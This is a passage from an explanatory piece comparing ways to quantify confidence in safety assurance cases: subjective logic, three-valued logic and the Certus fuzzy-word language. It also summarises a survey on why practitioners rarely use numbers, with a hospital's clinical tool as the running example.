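A probability of 0.5 may come from plenty of evidence that the chances are even, or from no evidence at all. Subjective logic distinguishes the two by replacing each probability with an opinion, made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, describe how to calculate an opinion from *r* favourable cases and *s* unfavourable ones:

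- belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

If an audit finds that clinicians caught 8 of the tool's 10 errors, the uncertainty is 2/12, or 0.17. If they caught 80 of 100, it is only 0.02. The success rate is 80% in both cases, but the board can see from the uncertainty that the second rate has much more evidence behind it.

Subjective logic still requires conditional judgements. For every step in the argument, the assessor must give one opinion about the conclusion if its supports hold and another if they don't. In their worked example, Herd and colleagues choose 0.95 belief and 0.05 uncertainty if the supports hold, and complete disbelief if they don't. If the hospital joined A and B with "and", a single opinion would have to cover all three rows in which a support fails, although the first assessor's entries for those rows range from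 0.20 to 0.90. Herd and colleagues leave how to elicit these opinions to future work, and note that larger arguments need more of them.

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, do without numbers. Most of them work at DNV, a company that assesses the safety of ships and industrial equipment. In their method, each claim is true, false or uncertain. An assessor may call it true or false only if the knowledge behind it is strong, which requires all of the following:

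- The evidence points consistently one way, and someone has looked for evidence against it.
- Its interpretation is uncontroversial.
- It comes from a trusted source without a conflict of interest, or another trusted party has verified it.
- The people who produced it used recognised methods correctly, or independent experts have approved the new methods.

A claim that falls short can still serve as an assumption if someone can enforce it, or can detect when it stops being true and respond. When a step depends on a side claim, the conclusion is uncertain unless the side claim is true. This rule avoids the error in the testing example, where doubt about independence cancelled out good evidence, although the conclusion is still no more than "uncertain".

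Hafver and colleagues give the example of a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. The tool found cracks about as well as experts who examined the same photographs, but experts might find more when they inspect the structure itself. That one doubt makes the top claim uncertain. Hafver and colleagues intend this result because they think nobody should accept an argument with unresolved uncertainty.

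At the hospital, the claim that the test data represent its patients would probably be uncertain, and so would the safety of the tool. The board would learn what to investigate next, but not whether it was close to an acceptable level of confidence or which improvement would help more. The assessor must still judge whether knowledge is strong, and two people may disagree about that as easily as about a probability. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real cases.

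Certus, a small programming language for safety cases, expresses confidence in words such as "low", "high" and "very high". Diemert and Weber (2025) define each word as a fuzzy set, a range with gradual edges. For instance, "high" fully covers probabilities from 0.6 to 0.8, and partly covers those from 0.5 to 0.6 and from 0.8 to 0.9. The assessor chooses a word for each item of evidence and writes rules for combining the words. In the paper's example of a car's cruise control, one rule allows at most "high" confidence in a claim supported only by a source code inspection, however good the inspection was.

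The rules must cover every combination of words, so together they form a conditional probability table in words instead of numbers. With seven words and two supports there are 49 combinations, although a single rule can cover many of them. Users can also write a rule once and apply it in several places. This may help explain why Diemert and Weber later estimated that Certus takes less effort on average than a Bayesian network, even though it requires more decisions in the worst case.

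A bad rule is as easy to miss when judgements are given in words as when they are given in numbers. Certus has a built-in rule that scores the words from 0 to 6 and averages the scores. If one support is "certain" and the other is "zero", the conclusion is "medium", even if the claim needs both. A reader can at least inspect the rule, but nobody has yet tested whether assessors find the Certus language usable or whether its results are trustworthy.

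### Why most practitioners do without a number

Few of the people who write and review safety cases use any of these calculations. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases in industries such as cars, aviation, defence and nuclear power. On average they had 16 years of experience in assurance. The interviews produced these counts:

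| Practice or opinion | People out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Used review by colleagues or independent reviewers | 19 |
| Looked for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) | 12 |
| Used checklists | 9 |
| Used a quantitative method on a real system | 2 |
| Had a negative opinion of quantitative methods | 13 |
| Had a positive opinion of them | 1 |

Some interviewees saw no evidence that the methods work, and feared that readers would trust a baseless number because numbers are reliable elsewhere in engineering. Others thought that a few figures could not capture an argument's content, or did not believe that people who understand a process well can turn that understanding into probabilities. One expected a regulator to ask for proof of a figure such as 86%, which would be hard to provide.

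When asked what prevents people from assessing confidence by any method, 13 respondents mentioned the extra work and 12 mentioned the lack of usable guidance. Ten said the results of quantitative methods are hard to interpret, and nine worried that assessors would reach different answers. One of them said, "you put totally different numbers, and then who do we trust?"

The survey is better evidence of why people avoid these methods than of how well they work. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional contacts, and none of the 13 critics clearly reported having used a quantitative method on a real system. Of the two participants who did, one was positive and the other's opinion was unclear.

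How people used confidence assessments also helps explain why they manage without numbers. Fourteen used the results to communicate with others, such as the managers responsible for a project, but only six used them to support a decision to deploy a system. A list of unresolved doubts may be better for communication than a percentage. The hospital could also leave out the number if its panel can't give reasons for the entries that matter, or if a serious objection to the argument remains unanswered. It would then give its board the evidence, the objections and what it would take to resolve each objection.

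Doing without a number requires judgement too. People who looked for defeaters found the work valuable but did not know when to stop, because there is always another possible objection. One participant thought that the profession relies too much on peer review. If the hospital chooses this option, it should decide beforehand who will look for objections, how long they will have, and which kinds of objection would stop the tool's deployment.
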